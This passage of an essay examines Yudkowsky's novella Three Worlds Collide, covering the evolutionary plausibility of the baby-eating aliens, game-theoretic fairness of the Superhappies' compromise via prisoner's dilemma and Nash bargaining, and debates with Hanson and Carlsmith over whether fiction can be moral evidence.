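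Shulman agreed that there was "no contradiction" but called the Babyeaters a "probabilistic surprise", meaning that they are possible but unlikely. Their possibility was enough to illustrate that values are contingent, but Shulman wanted the story to work as a warning, and he thought Yudkowsky should have started from something common on Earth for that purpose.

Shulman was more pessimistic than the story. He guessed that a large share of evolved civilisations, perhaps the great majority, have moralities at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters', though he said it was hard to be confident. He also thought there was an example both more probable and more abhorrent than the Babyeaters. Yudkowsky asked him twice to name one, but the exchange ends without an answer.

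### Beetles that eat larvae and hens that don't fight

One experiment did support Yudkowsky. In the 1970s the American biologist Michael Wade tried to produce group selection artificially in flour beetles, small pests that live in stored grain. He started many separate colonies with 16 adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. In one set of colonies he used the largest to found the next generation, and in another he used the smallest. In a third set he didn't choose between colonies.

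*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the colonies Wade had selected for large size averaged 178 adults, while those he had selected for small size averaged 20. The small colonies were small because the beetles had become more cannibalistic, eating other beetles' eggs and larvae, not because they had fewer young. Yudkowsky's essay uses the result to show that evolution doesn't favor a solution just because humans find it attractive.

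Cannibalism went down in the colonies that Wade selected for large size, so group selection can reduce the eating of young as well as increase it. Babyeater tribes fought wars of extermination, which larger tribes would presumably tend to win, so selection among them was more like Wade's selection for large colonies. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that Babyeaters could evolve than it seems. The comparison isn't exact, because the Babyeaters' winnowing leaves the tribe with more adults in the end, whereas cannibalism among beetles just leaves fewer beetles.

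William Muir, an animal breeder in Indiana, got a more peaceful result with hens. The biologist David Sloan Wilson describes the experiment in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens were bullies who kept their cage-mates from laying. After six generations the hens were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became peaceful and egg production rose by 160%.

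Wilson complains that results like these have hardly changed biologists' minds about group selection in the wild. Pinker (2012) thinks group selection makes less sense the more carefully one considers it (*The False Allure of Group Selection*). In both Wade's and Muir's experiments, a human decided which groups would breed. The experiments therefore show that group selection can produce cannibals or peaceful hens, but not how often it does so in nature.

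### How animals treat the young

Killing the young is common even without group selection. In 2014 the biologists Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard compared 260 species of mammals and found reports of males killing infants in nearly half of them. Chimpanzees sometimes kill infants and eat them. But males usually kill other males' offspring, often so that the mother will be ready to mate again sooner. Mothers often try to stop them.

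Burying beetles are more like the Babyeaters. A pair buries a dead mouse or bird as food for its young and often produces more larvae than the carcass can feed. The parents then eat some of the larvae and raise the rest. This resembles the Babyeaters' winnowing, but no tribe has to enforce it, because the parents eat some of their own young to help the others survive. This suggests that Yudkowsky didn't need the common pen to explain why parents would eat their children, though he did need it to explain the sacred duty to treat everybody's children alike.

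One commenter on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* wondered why the children in the pen didn't eat each other. A child who ate its rivals early would be more likely to survive the winnowing, and on Earth the young often eat each other. In *Far from powerless ant larvae* (2014), Eva Schultner and colleagues report that even ant larvae cannibalise within their own nest.

Kinship also matters here. Indian meal moth caterpillars sometimes eat their siblings. According to SciTechDaily, Volker Rudolf, Mike Boots and colleagues found that the caterpillars evolved to be less cannibalistic when simple changes to their habitat forced them to live close to their siblings. The children in a Babyeater pen, most of whom aren't siblings, would have less reason to hold back.

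The Nazca booby, a Pacific seabird, might be the example Yudkowsky asked for. The female often lays two eggs, apparently as insurance in case one fails. If both hatch, the older chick pushes the younger out of the nest, where it dies, and the parents don't interfere. In a civilisation descended from such birds, most people would have either killed a sibling in their first days of life or hatched alone. They might come to regard the killing as a tragedy or as the first proof of good character, and we can't tell which from the birds.

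### Whether cooperation leads to the same morality

The best reason to think Babyeaters are unlikely is that a species has to cooperate to build spaceships. Cooperation doesn't work well among creatures who break promises and never return favours, so any species that builds them will probably value honesty and fairness to some extent. Large brains also tend to need long childhoods, which require devoted parents.

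Darwin gives this argument some support in the same book where he imagined the murderous bees. He thought that parental affection was the basis of the social instincts, and that communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. If so, most social species might turn out kinder than bees. Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, describes Darwin's account as an appeal to group selection as well as to family feeling.

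Human societies agree about morality to a surprising extent. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours and dividing things fairly. They found 962 judgements, and in 961 of them people thought the cooperative behaviour was good. This fits the view of Sharon Street, who uses the same sort of agreement in her argument against moral realism. But all 60 societies were human, so we can't tell from them how much of the agreement comes from the need to cooperate and how much from belonging to one species.

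Problems of cooperation also often have more than one solution. A commenter on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* asked how the Babyeaters could manage without forgiveness, since two sides that always retaliate can get stuck in an endless feud. Another answered that a feud also ends if one side exterminates the other and all its allies. Humans have used both methods. Forgiveness leads to smaller losses, especially if the other side is strong, but a species that needs to end feuds won't necessarily discover it.

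A more serious problem for this argument is that the Babyeaters already have most of the traits it predicts. They are loyal to their friends, punish cheats and love their children, and they have lived in peace since they adopted science. Cooperation gives a creature reasons to treat others well if they can help or hurt it. The children in the pen can do neither yet, and the few who survive will grow up to believe in the winnowing. Darwin noticed that animals direct their sympathy only towards members of their own community, and a community can exclude its own young.

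The effort of raising children probably protects most of them from being eaten. A human mother carries a child for nine months and then feeds it for years, so a tribe that ate most of its children would soon have nobody left to farm. Among animals on Earth, octopuses come closest to being clever and having young that take little effort to raise. Many octopus species lay thousands of eggs, but octopuses mostly live alone, and the mothers usually die around the time the eggs hatch, so there is no tribe to build a pen for the young. If intelligence nearly always requires children who take a lot of effort to raise, few civilisations will have started out by eating them. A species could still mistreat strangers and animals, since their killers don't have to raise them.

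## Whether the Superhappies' compromise was fair

In the second part of *Three Worlds Collide*, the Babyeaters respond to the difference in values by sending the crew of the *Impossible Possible World* a long, carefully composed message urging humans to eat their children. One of their arguments is that a species that spawns hundreds of young and eats nearly all of them will evolve faster and survive longer, which should appeal to any species. Nobody on the ship is convinced. The Lord Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have tried spawning thousands of children to evolve even faster, and it turns out that they could but haven't. They were also eating their children long before they knew about evolution, so this can't be their real reason.

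Akon had thought about writing a similar message to the Babyeaters but couldn't see how to persuade them. Even if neither side can argue the other out of its values, they still have to decide how to treat each other. The Superhappies propose that each species change its values partway towards the others'. Akon thinks this might be the best general procedure for such meetings, but many readers thought it was just a conquest.

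### The true prisoner's dilemma

Akon judges both alien species by the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, the police hold two criminals in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's, so two selfish prisoners will both testify, though each would serve less time if both stayed silent.

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008), Yudkowsky complains that the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma is fake because almost nobody is as selfish as it assumes. Most people would mind sending a partner to prison for three years, so they already prefer that both stay silent. He restores the dilemma by giving the players different values. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that a machine from another dimension wants to use for paperclips. Each side can cooperate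 or try to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some.

| | The machine cooperates | The machine seizes more |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans seize more | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

A kind person has as much reason to seize the substance as a selfish one, because giving up a billion lives for two paperclips seems outrageous. But the machine cares as little about lives as humans do about paperclips, and if both sides seize the substance, half as many people survive as if both had cooperated. A reader in a later discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggested that the survivors would need paperclips. Yudkowsky had ruled this out by making the machine care only about paperclips in its own universe. He also suggested that an alien who cares only about sorting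 pebbles could replace the machine.

Robin Hanson objected that the numbers in such a table are supposed to include everything the players care about, including each other. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that telling students this has little effect until they see an example where the numbers are believable.

Akon repeats the essay almost word for word when the Lord Pilot and the Lady Sensory want to destroy the Babyeater ship and send an army to rescue the children. The Babyeaters have held their fire even though they know that humans don't eat their young, so he refuses to fire first. But it isn't clear that he is in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer peace to a fight. Humans are stronger than the Babyeaters and could probably win a war and save the children. By the Lady Sensory's values, war is better than peace even if the Babyeaters fight back. The Superhappies are stronger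 still and have even less to fear, so Akon's reasoning gives them little reason to hold back.

In the True Ending, the crew destroys Huygens. One commenter pointed out that this shows the crew would rather both sides refuse to compromise than both agree. If so, humans and Superhappies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma either, though a reader who would have accepted the offer may think they are.

*Babyeater's dilemma*, a post from 2011, extends the problem to civilisations that never meet. It imagines ten worlds that will never change their values. Each expects to score 19 if every world serves only its own values, and more if they all compromise. One commenter replied that a humanity willing to make such deals would be open to blackmail by worlds it had merely simulated. The compromise in the post is milder than the Superhappies', since each world would keep its values and change only its actions.

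### What the crew had planned for the Babyeaters

Before the Lady 3rd states her terms, the Master of Fandom, the ship's expert on stories, summarises the crew's best ideas for dealing with the Babyeaters. They would ask the Superhappies to alter the children's minds so that they never want to eat their young. They would sterilise the adults, or imprison any who wouldn't surrender. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of the adults and keep enough alive to preserve the culture for the children. Akon starts to ask what the same treatment would mean for humans, and the Master admits that the crew has already discussed this at length.

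The Superhappies' plan for humans closely resembles the humans' plan for the Babyeaters. Each aims to stop adults from letting children suffer for the sake of values that the children don't share. Both the humans and the Superhappies are willing to change minds without permission and to use force on adults who resist. The human plan is harsher, because the Babyeater adults get nothing in return and may die.

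The comparison makes it hard for the crew to object in principle to a stronger species changing a weaker one, and Akon doesn't try. It doesn't show that the two interventions are equally justified, because few human childhoods are as bad as a month of dying inside a parent.

### Whether refusing was a betrayal

Several readers asked whether the Superhappies had defected by firing on the Babyeater ship. Yudkowsky answered that, from the Superhappies' standpoint, the Babyeaters had defected first. The Superhappies had offered to merge values, which they consider cooperative, and the Babyeaters had refused.

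Yudkowsky was explaining the Superhappies' view and may not share it. That view depends on a change in what "cooperate" means. When the humans had the upper hand, cooperating meant not shooting, and the Babyeaters never shot at anyone. One commenter noticed the change and thought the humans were pretending that the Superhappies hadn't defected.

Another commenter argued that the refusal showed the offer wasn't symmetrical, because fair-minded Babyeaters wouldn't have proposed the same terms if they had been stronger. A third, who wrote that "the babyeaters were nicer," thought the Superhappies should have offered more in return until they reached a deal the Babyeaters would accept, even if it was more than the Superhappies were willing to give. That would have given the two sides a range to negotiate within. Instead, the Superhappies made an offer they expected the Babyeaters to reject, then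 blew up the Babyeaters' ship.

The Lady 3rd seems to know that there is a better procedure, because she says the humans should come up with their own proposal before hearing hers. She then tells them hers anyway. The terms also protect her side more than the others. The Superhappies will learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures only if their total pleasure doesn't fall much, but the humans and Babyeaters get no similar guarantee about the things they value most. Some of what is offered in return isn't worth much to the recipients. One reader, for example, saw no need for the Superhappies to acquire a sense of humour for humanity's sake.

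In *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide*, one reader thought the Superhappies should have taken both species' resistance as a sign that their method was wrong. Someone replied that the Superhappies care less about consent than humans do. The first reader answered that this undermines the Superhappies' case for intervening, which was that human adults ignore what their children want.

The best defence of the Superhappies is that Babyeater children die while the adults negotiate. If a settlement needs the Babyeaters' agreement, they can keep eating their children by saying no. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and didn't wait for each of them to agree. Hardly anyone now thinks this was unfair to the owners, and a more common complaint is that the people they had enslaved got nothing.

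Similarly, the Superhappies' treatment of the Babyeaters makes more sense as a law that compensates those it restrains than as a compromise. This reading explains why the Superhappies still intend to eat infants for the Babyeaters' sake after the Babyeaters have refused. When a commenter asked about this, Yudkowsky said the Superhappies were being nice. But the reading doesn't clearly justify killing the Babyeater crew. The Lady 3rd had earlier asked Akon why he hadn't disabled the Babyeaters' ship, which suggests that disabling it might have been enough.

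### How strength changes a fair bargain

Economists have a standard account of fair division between two parties who can each walk away, which the American mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It begins with the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If the two sides' scores from a settlement are u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, and their scores without one are d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the settlement that makes

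(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)

as large as possible, provided neither side does worse than it would without a deal.

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a settlement if another would be better for one side and no worse for the other. It treats the two sides alike if their situations are alike. Its result stays the same if options the sides wouldn't have chosen are removed. It also stays the same if one side's score is measured in different units. The last condition is useful here because nobody knows how to compare a Superhappy's pleasure with a Babyeater's sense of duty.

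Suppose the Superhappies and Babyeaters bargain only over how many children to spare, out of those the Babyeaters would normally eat. The Superhappies score 1 point for each percent spared, and the Babyeaters score 1 point for each percent eaten, so any settlement is worth 100 points in total. If talks fail, they go to war, and the winner decides what happens to all the children. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would lower each side's score by 20 points, each side's disagreement score is 50 − 20 = 30. The Nash solution is then a score of 50 each, because the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement scores is 20 × 20 = 400, whereas a split of 60 and 40 would give only 30 × 10 = 300.

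| If talks fail | Disagreement scores (Superhappies, Babyeaters) | Nash solution (Superhappies, Babyeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| An even war that costs each side 20 points | 30, 30 | 50, 50 |
| The same war, but the Superhappies have a 90% chance of winning | 70, −10 | 90, 10 |
| The Superhappies have a 90% chance of winning, and the war costs them only 2 points | 88, −10 | 99, 1 |
| The Babyeaters cut their starlines first, at a cost of 20 points to themselves | 0, 80 | 10, 90 |

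The "fair" settlement moves from half the children living to nearly all of them because one side has better weapons, though neither side's values change from row to row. The basic idea of *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, that rivals can gain by making deals, holds in every row, since both sides do better than they would without a deal. But the weaker side's only gain may be avoiding something worse, as when someone hands a wallet to an armed robber.

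The last row may explain why the Superhappies attack without warning. The Babyeaters know how to blow up stars. If their ship had got home with news of the Superhappies' plans, they could have threatened to cut themselves off, and the Superhappies would have had to offer much more. One commenter who wanted the humans to use the same threat suggested setting up automatic bombs so that the Superhappies would believe it.

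Nash's rule also leaves out the children, because they aren't one of the two parties. In the first row, half of them still die, yet the bargain is fair by Nash's conditions. This seems like a good reason not to treat the case as a bargain between adults.

If we ignored threats and used peace as the disagreement point, the Babyeaters would already have 100 points, because both sides would go home and the Babyeaters would go on eating all the children they eat now. This might seem fairer, but the Babyeaters would then agree to stop only if the Superhappies offered them something they valued more. The infant-eating was an attempt at this, and the Babyeaters' refusal suggests it wasn't enough.

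Akon thinks the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been weaker. If he is right, they deserve some credit, because their terms don't depend on who would win a war, and their strength matters only if someone refuses those terms.

### Counting groups and meeting strangers

Anyone who mixes the species' values without regard to military strength still has to decide how much each species counts. The Lady 3rd doesn't say what weights she has used. The simplest rule would give each of the three species a weight of one third.

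One commenter found a way for humans to exploit a rule like this. Most human colonies connect to each other only through Earth, so blowing up Earth's sun would cut them off from one another. The Superhappies would eventually find the colonies and make a separate compromise with each, and every compromise would make the combined values more human. If ten isolated colonies each counted as much as the Babyeaters or the Superhappies, human values would have a weight of 10/12, or about 83%, even though fewer humans would be left.

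Counting all humans as one party, wherever they live, is the obvious remedy, but someone would have to decide when two groups had become different enough to count separately. After a few centuries apart, the colonies might differ from each other as much as Akon's generation differs from the Confessor's.

Counting individuals instead of groups would reward whichever side had the most children. Yudkowsky said he had considered having the characters discuss the species' populations and rates of expansion. He left that discussion out, mainly because it raised the question of what would happen if one side committed to expanding even faster.

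Another commenter wondered what would become of the Superhappies if they kept meeting new species that all changed them in the same direction. A single nova attracted three civilisations, so there are probably many more. If the Superhappies adopted an equal mix of their own values and the other species' values at each meeting, half of their values would be original after one meeting and a quarter after two. After ten, less than 0.1% would be original, while half would come from the last species they met. The result would depend heavily on the order of the meetings, which has nothing to do with fairness.

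They could avoid this by keeping a record and giving every species they had ever met an equal share. The order of the meetings would no longer matter, but after ten meetings each species would still have only one eleventh of the mixture. One reader thought a policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values "into oblivion". That may be too strong, since species that already shared some values would keep them. The Superhappies' guarantee about their own pleasure might also slow the change, though only for them. But humans who accepted the offer to keep most of their way of life might not keep it for long, because they would be joining a civilisation that expected to change again whenever it met another species.

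### Leaving others alone

Some readers thought nobody needed to merge values. One was annoyed that the crew didn't seriously consider leaving the Babyeaters to their "reprehensible cultural practices" and expecting to be left alone in return. Another thought that to survive, a species has to be slow to act against customs it finds abhorrent, and would have expected real humans to condemn the Babyeaters and do nothing. Someone replied that people have fought many wars over religion and politics.

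The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the Babyeaters in two essays from January 2024. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, he uses them as an image of nature's indifference, alongside wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. He finds in Yudkowsky's work an outlook he calls "deep atheism", the view that neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good on its own.

(In a note, Carlsmith also questions Yudkowsky's use of Wade's beetle experiment. In the paper Yudkowsky cites, he found that beetles selected for small colonies ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than the control group. This conflicts with the usual account, though he allows that the result may come from a different paper.)

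People with this outlook can't assume that aliens will become kinder if left to themselves, so they may be tempted to take control wherever they can. Carlsmith argues against this in *Being nicer than Clippy*. "Clippy" is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips and would take everyone's atoms to make them. Carlsmith thinks decent people want different things from Clippy and also treat someone else's wish not to die as a reason not to kill them, even if that person's values seem pointless.

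Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine humans who obey the law, are kind to their neighbours, and spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. He thinks a visitor to a planet of peaceful paperclip-makers should mostly leave them alone too. This tolerance clearly extends to a Pebblesorter who builds heaps of 7, but not to one who kills a heretic.

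The rule has limits. Parents may not torture their children, even in their own living rooms. Carlsmith thinks an outsider can be justified in crossing a boundary, often because someone inside it is already violating a more important one. He points out that Yudkowsky made his aliens eat suffering children rather than waste their resources on something dull. The crew's wish to intervene therefore doesn't show that a difference in values alone justifies force.

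This rule fairly clearly allows outsiders to stop the Babyeater adults, because they are killing children who want to live. But it doesn't permit everything in the Superhappies' plan. Stopping the adults from eating sentient children doesn't require removing the adults' own pain or romantic troubles, let alone making humans eat infants.

The rule also favours the gentlest method that works. One commenter suggested separating the adults from the children and changing future children before they become sentient, so that they never want to eat their young. The Lord Pilot proposes altering the Babyeaters to have one child at a time, but the Xenopsychologist says they would grow up loathing themselves because they couldn't eat babies. The Superhappies' idea is quite a good one by this standard. The children would run and protest but have no self-awareness until after the hunt, so the adults could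 keep the hunt without anyone suffering in it.

The rule is less clear about human children. The Superhappies might argue that a parent who could end a child's pain but refuses is like one who denies a child an anaesthetic, which many humans would call abuse. A human parent could answer that ordinary pain protects children and isn't something the parent inflicts. That answer is weaker if the Superhappies can replace the protection. Even then, their argument would at most justify relieving the children's pain, and adults could keep their own embarrassment and heartbreak.

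The Babyeaters would probably reject the rule. They have a strong taboo against war between tribes, so they could agree that nobody should invade anyone else's territory and still say that a child has no claim against the tribe until it has survived the winnowing. Carlsmith admits that his kind of tolerance isn't neutral and relies on particular human values to set its limits. He can explain to a Babyeater why humans would leave its crystal farms alone but intervene to protect its children, but the explanation assumes that the children matter morally.

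## Whether a story can be evidence about morality

Readers of *Three Worlds Collide* hardly need an argument that the Babyeaters' children matter, because they have already read about them screaming. Some readers distrusted the novella for this reason. In a comment on the epilogue, Hanson (2009), the economist who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, wrote that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, though they don't like to admit it, so a good writer can change those beliefs by choosing which dilemmas people consider and in what order. He expected Yudkowsky had chosen his dilemmas to lead readers to his own views, and saw no reason to think those views were better than any other novelist's. He would rather learn from philosophers and other academics who make their arguments explicit.

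Suppose a reader believes both that parents may decide how to raise their children and that nobody may let a child suffer needlessly. A story about Babyeaters draws attention to the second belief, while a story about a government that takes children away from a religious minority draws attention to the first. The reader may finish each story favoring a different principle, though neither writer has to say anything false.

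An anonymous reader agreed with Yudkowsky more after finishing the novella and called that "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". The reader added that fiction can have this effect even when it isn't very good, and gave Ayn Rand as an example.

The Canadian science fiction writer Peter Watts was more enthusiastic. In *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a review he posted while the instalments were still appearing, he called the novella the sort of first-contact story Jonathan Swift might have written if he "had had a background in game theory". He described the Babyeaters' civilisation as "undeniably moral" and liked how hard the crew found it to say why eating babies is wrong. He hadn't seen either ending, so his praise for the problem doesn't extend to Yudkowsky's solution.

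One of Watts's readers, DB Ellis, thought the Babyeaters were simply mistaken and the Superhappies overreacted to mild human suffering. Watts answered that "mild" depends on what a person is used to, since two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man but make Bill Gates miserable. Ellis agreed that the sufferer's own experience is what counts, and suggested that the Superhappies use their technology to make the Babyeaters feel what their children feel.

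### Yudkowsky's defence of fiction

Yudkowsky replied in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, three days after the epilogue. He said he had set out his explicit arguments before he dared to publish the story, and had presented the Superhappies' case in the best possible light. Hanson wasn't convinced. He thought that fiction makes sneaky persuasion easier, and that readers shouldn't lower their guard against it just because the author has argued more openly elsewhere.

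One commenter agreed that the story treats the Superhappies' argument fairly but thought it treats their ending unfairly. The surrender takes up one instalment, mostly about how much everyone dreads the future, while the True Ending gets two, which include the prediction market trick and the best of the characters' conversations. Still, if Yudkowsky was trying to manipulate his readers, he didn't do it well, since another commenter who already preferred the Superhappy ending said the story had strengthened that preference.

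Yudkowsky also argued that a story can be a valid moral argument, and gave the example of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel about American slavery. It makes readers imagine being a mother separated from her child or a man whipped for refusing to whip another slave. On the fixed-reference reading, sympathy for people in pain is part of the standard that "right" refers to. A reader who feels this sympathy is therefore applying the standard, while someone who knows slavery only from account books has not yet applied all of it. Creatures without sympathy could read the novel and see nothing wrong with slavery, but Yudkowsky thinks they would be asking a different question.

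The Babyeaters show the limits of this defence. They also write fiction, and might well have a classic about a parent who is tempted to spare a child but finds the strength to eat it. That story would appeal to a Babyeater's sense of what is good, as Stowe's does to a human's, so it would be just as valid by Babyeater standards. Stories can help creatures notice what they already care about, but can't show an outsider that it is worth caring about. Ellis's plan might fail for a similar reason, because the Babyeaters already love their children and admire themselves for overcoming that love.

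A commenter objected that people kept slaves for thousands of years, though they presumably had sympathy. Yudkowsky answered that sympathy can be switched off, and that the right book, or a slave who rescued the owner's daughter, might switch it on again. Hanson doubted that Stowe had converted many slaveholders. He suspected that well-regarded antislavery novels mostly showed readers which way fashionable opinion was moving. If he is right, the book's fame is weak evidence of how strong its argument was, but the argument itself is no weaker.

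Yvain, who had argued for the relativist reading of the parable, had a more serious objection. He imagined a novel about a girl who works in a sweatshop and dies of her injuries. It could be as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but it wouldn't settle whether to ban sweatshops, because it might leave out the arguments against a ban. He compared a reader who took it as proof to a man who dismisses global warming because last night was cold. He later conceded that "slaves suffer" is a good point against slavery and that a novel can make people feel its force. But a novel can also make one good point so vivid that readers stop weighing it against others.

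Yudkowsky had an example of this himself. In an earlier debate, he had asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. (The number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high.) Stuart Armstrong, who thought the torture was worse, posted a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky thought the proper reply was one story for every dust speck, and he tried to email the words "DUST SPECK" repeated for about a thousand lines, but the mailing software blocked the message.

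The novella has the same difficulty with numbers. Yudkowsky can show one official pleading for the children of Huygens, but he can't show fifteen billion deaths, or what losing pain would mean to everyone else. Readers have to weigh those by arithmetic, with little help from the story.

He still thought abstract argument was easier to abuse than fiction. Anyone can write "slavery is good for the slave", but it is much harder to write a believable story in which that is true, because readers notice when the characters stop behaving like people. The point is fair for human characters but weaker for aliens, because readers have no experience of crystalline parents to check the story against.

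### Feelings that cost nothing

In *Beware Detached Detail*, Hanson gives another reason to distrust vivid stories. He argues that concrete detail makes people feel they are thinking realistically even when nothing depends on what they think. A film can let viewers feel sure they would have freed slaves or fought the Nazis. He observes that people rarely watch films about helping poor neighbours or illegal immigrants, whom they might actually have to help.

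One of Yudkowsky's characters had already made a similar point. In *Interlude with the Confessor*, the novella's fourth part, Akon is certain that humanity would have done whatever it took to save the Babyeaters' children if the Superhappies had never come. The Confessor replies, to Akon's disbelief, that people would feel that way when they first heard the news, but would then work out how much money and how many lives it would take, wait for somebody else to act first, and gradually get used to the situation.

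If the Confessor and Hanson are right, a reader's horror at the Babyeaters is fairly good evidence that the reader thinks eating children is wrong, but much weaker evidence of what the reader would give up to stop it. This matters for the ending, where readers, whose own lives are not at risk, have to decide how many lives a principle is worth.

Hanson explained his own way of writing in *Against Propaganda*. He argued that a writer who avoids stories, emotion and even eloquence gives up some power to persuade, and so signals that persuasion isn't the aim. He admitted that a plain style can make information harder to take in, but he thought writers who believe a livelier style would inform people better should ask themselves whether that belief is just an excuse.

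In his answer, *Informers and Persuaders*, Yudkowsky imagines an academic world in which nobody cares about status. Persuaders want converts to a theory, while Informers want readers to have the evidence. Yudkowsky thinks Informers would sometimes tell stories too. An Informer might describe a man called James who came to the lab every Wednesday at 2pm and grimaced as he swallowed two yellow pills, rather than write that subjects received a drug. Readers would then also learn how often he took the drug and that somebody was watching. But in a paper on a simple question of fact, an Informer would never tell a story to arouse emotion. Hanson complained that this imaginary world ignored how real writers and readers behave.

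Yudkowsky treated moral arguments as a separate case, because the relevant facts arouse emotion whoever presents them. He thought the question in such cases is whether the writer has collected the facts "evenhandedly versus lopsidedly". By that test, the arguments in his own story are fairly even, since the Superhappies' spokeswoman wins many of her exchanges with Akon, but the two endings are lopsided.

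### Philosophers and the order of cases

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* in 1980 for a thought experiment built to draw out a particular judgement. He was criticising an argument about whether computers can understand language, but he later wrote that intuition pumps can be excellent tools. He advised changing each detail of a thought experiment, like turning the knobs on a machine, to see whether the judgement changes, an approach he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. If the judgement depends on a detail that shouldn't matter, it isn't worth much. Weijers did this with the experience machine by making the person in it a stranger.

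Hanson's worry was partly about the order of dilemmas, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether order affects professional philosophers' judgments. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), they gave pairs of cases to philosophers, to academics in other fields and to people outside universities. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in the first case by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the second by pushing one person into its path. Participants read the cases in different orders.

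People who have just read about the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, so the order affects whether the two acts seem morally alike. The philosophers' judgements shifted with the order about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases also affected which principles the philosophers accepted.

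A second study, "Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection" (2015), tried to remove the effect by making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, were no less affected. Describing the same outcome as lives saved or as lives lost also influenced their answers.

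These results support Hanson's suspicion of chosen dilemmas but weaken his case for preferring philosophers, who seem to be open to the same influence. Explicit argument still has an advantage, because a critic can take the cases out of a paper, rearrange them and publish the result. Readers of the novella did some of this in the comments, though a plot is harder to rearrange.

The second study also casts doubt on Dennett's advice, because telling people to imagine variations didn't help. But a short pause for private thought may not be enough. Writing out the variations and giving them to people who haven't read the original would be a better test.

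Nobody seems to have tested whether the order of events in *Three Worlds Collide* affects readers' moral judgments, though an obvious experiment would be to swap the order in which the crew meets the aliens. In the published version, the crew first decides that Babyeater adults can't be allowed to let their children suffer, and then hears the Superhappies make the same argument about humans. If the crew met the Superhappies first, it might insist that no species has the right to reform another, and readers who agreed might then be slower to support interfering with the Babyeaters, even though the facts would be the same in both versions.

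Order effects are a particular problem for the fixed-reference reading, whose standard takes account of arguments that people haven't heard yet. If people who met the Superhappies first ended up with different values from those who met the Babyeaters first, even after hearing every argument, there would be no single answer to what they would think. The experiments don't show that this would happen, because they measured shifts after only a few short cases, and the shifts might disappear in someone who had considered thousands. But Yudkowsky needs them to disappear, or nearly disappear, and he hasn't shown that they would.

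### Changing one detail at a time

In the parable, a wrong heap upsets Pebblesorters but doesn't injure them. Suppose instead that seeing a heap of 8 pebbles gave every Pebblesorter a migraine. A human visitor would then have a good reason to scatter the heap even if she didn't care about primes, and 8 would be no more or less correct than before. Readers who consider the Pebblesorters' concerns meaningless may think so only because nobody gets hurt. Even if wrong heaps caused migraines, killing a heretic over a heap of 15 pebbles would be wrong if someone could just knock the heap over.

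The choice of primes strongly affects how readers judge the story. Suppose correctness depended instead on the number of pebbles, their colours, who had gathered them and what other heaps stood nearby, in a combination that no reader could work out. At'gra'len'ley would have no proof to offer. Readers couldn't tell which country had made a mistake, or whether either had, and the Heap Relativists would look much more sensible.

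This version is closer to the human situation as Yudkowsky describes it, because nobody can write out the standard. An outsider might still find evidence that the Pebblesorters were tracking something, for example by studying a thousand old verdicts and predicting the next hundred. But good predictions would show only that their judgements had a pattern, not that a Pebblesorter who broke it was wrong rather than just unusual. The parable makes it easy to believe in a hidden standard because readers can work out the Pebblesorters' standard for themselves.

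Suppose the Babyeaters' young had no feelings, as the Superhappies propose. Most of the case for sending an army would disappear, though many people would still find eating the young disgusting. The change would not make it any clearer what the Babyeater word for "good" refers to, as in the version with crystal models of children.

In the novella, Yudkowsky stipulates that the crew knows what the children feel. One of Watts's readers refused to believe it. An analyst had given up on analysing the human ship's own economy because alien ideas had confused the analysis, yet the crew had apparently understood an entire alien archive. The reader concluded that humans would be fools to rearrange a civilisation over a wrong they couldn't be sure was happening. Ellis replied that the story is a thought experiment, so Yudkowsky may stipulate whatever he likes. That is true, but in a real encounter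 most of the argument would probably be about whether humans knew what the children felt.

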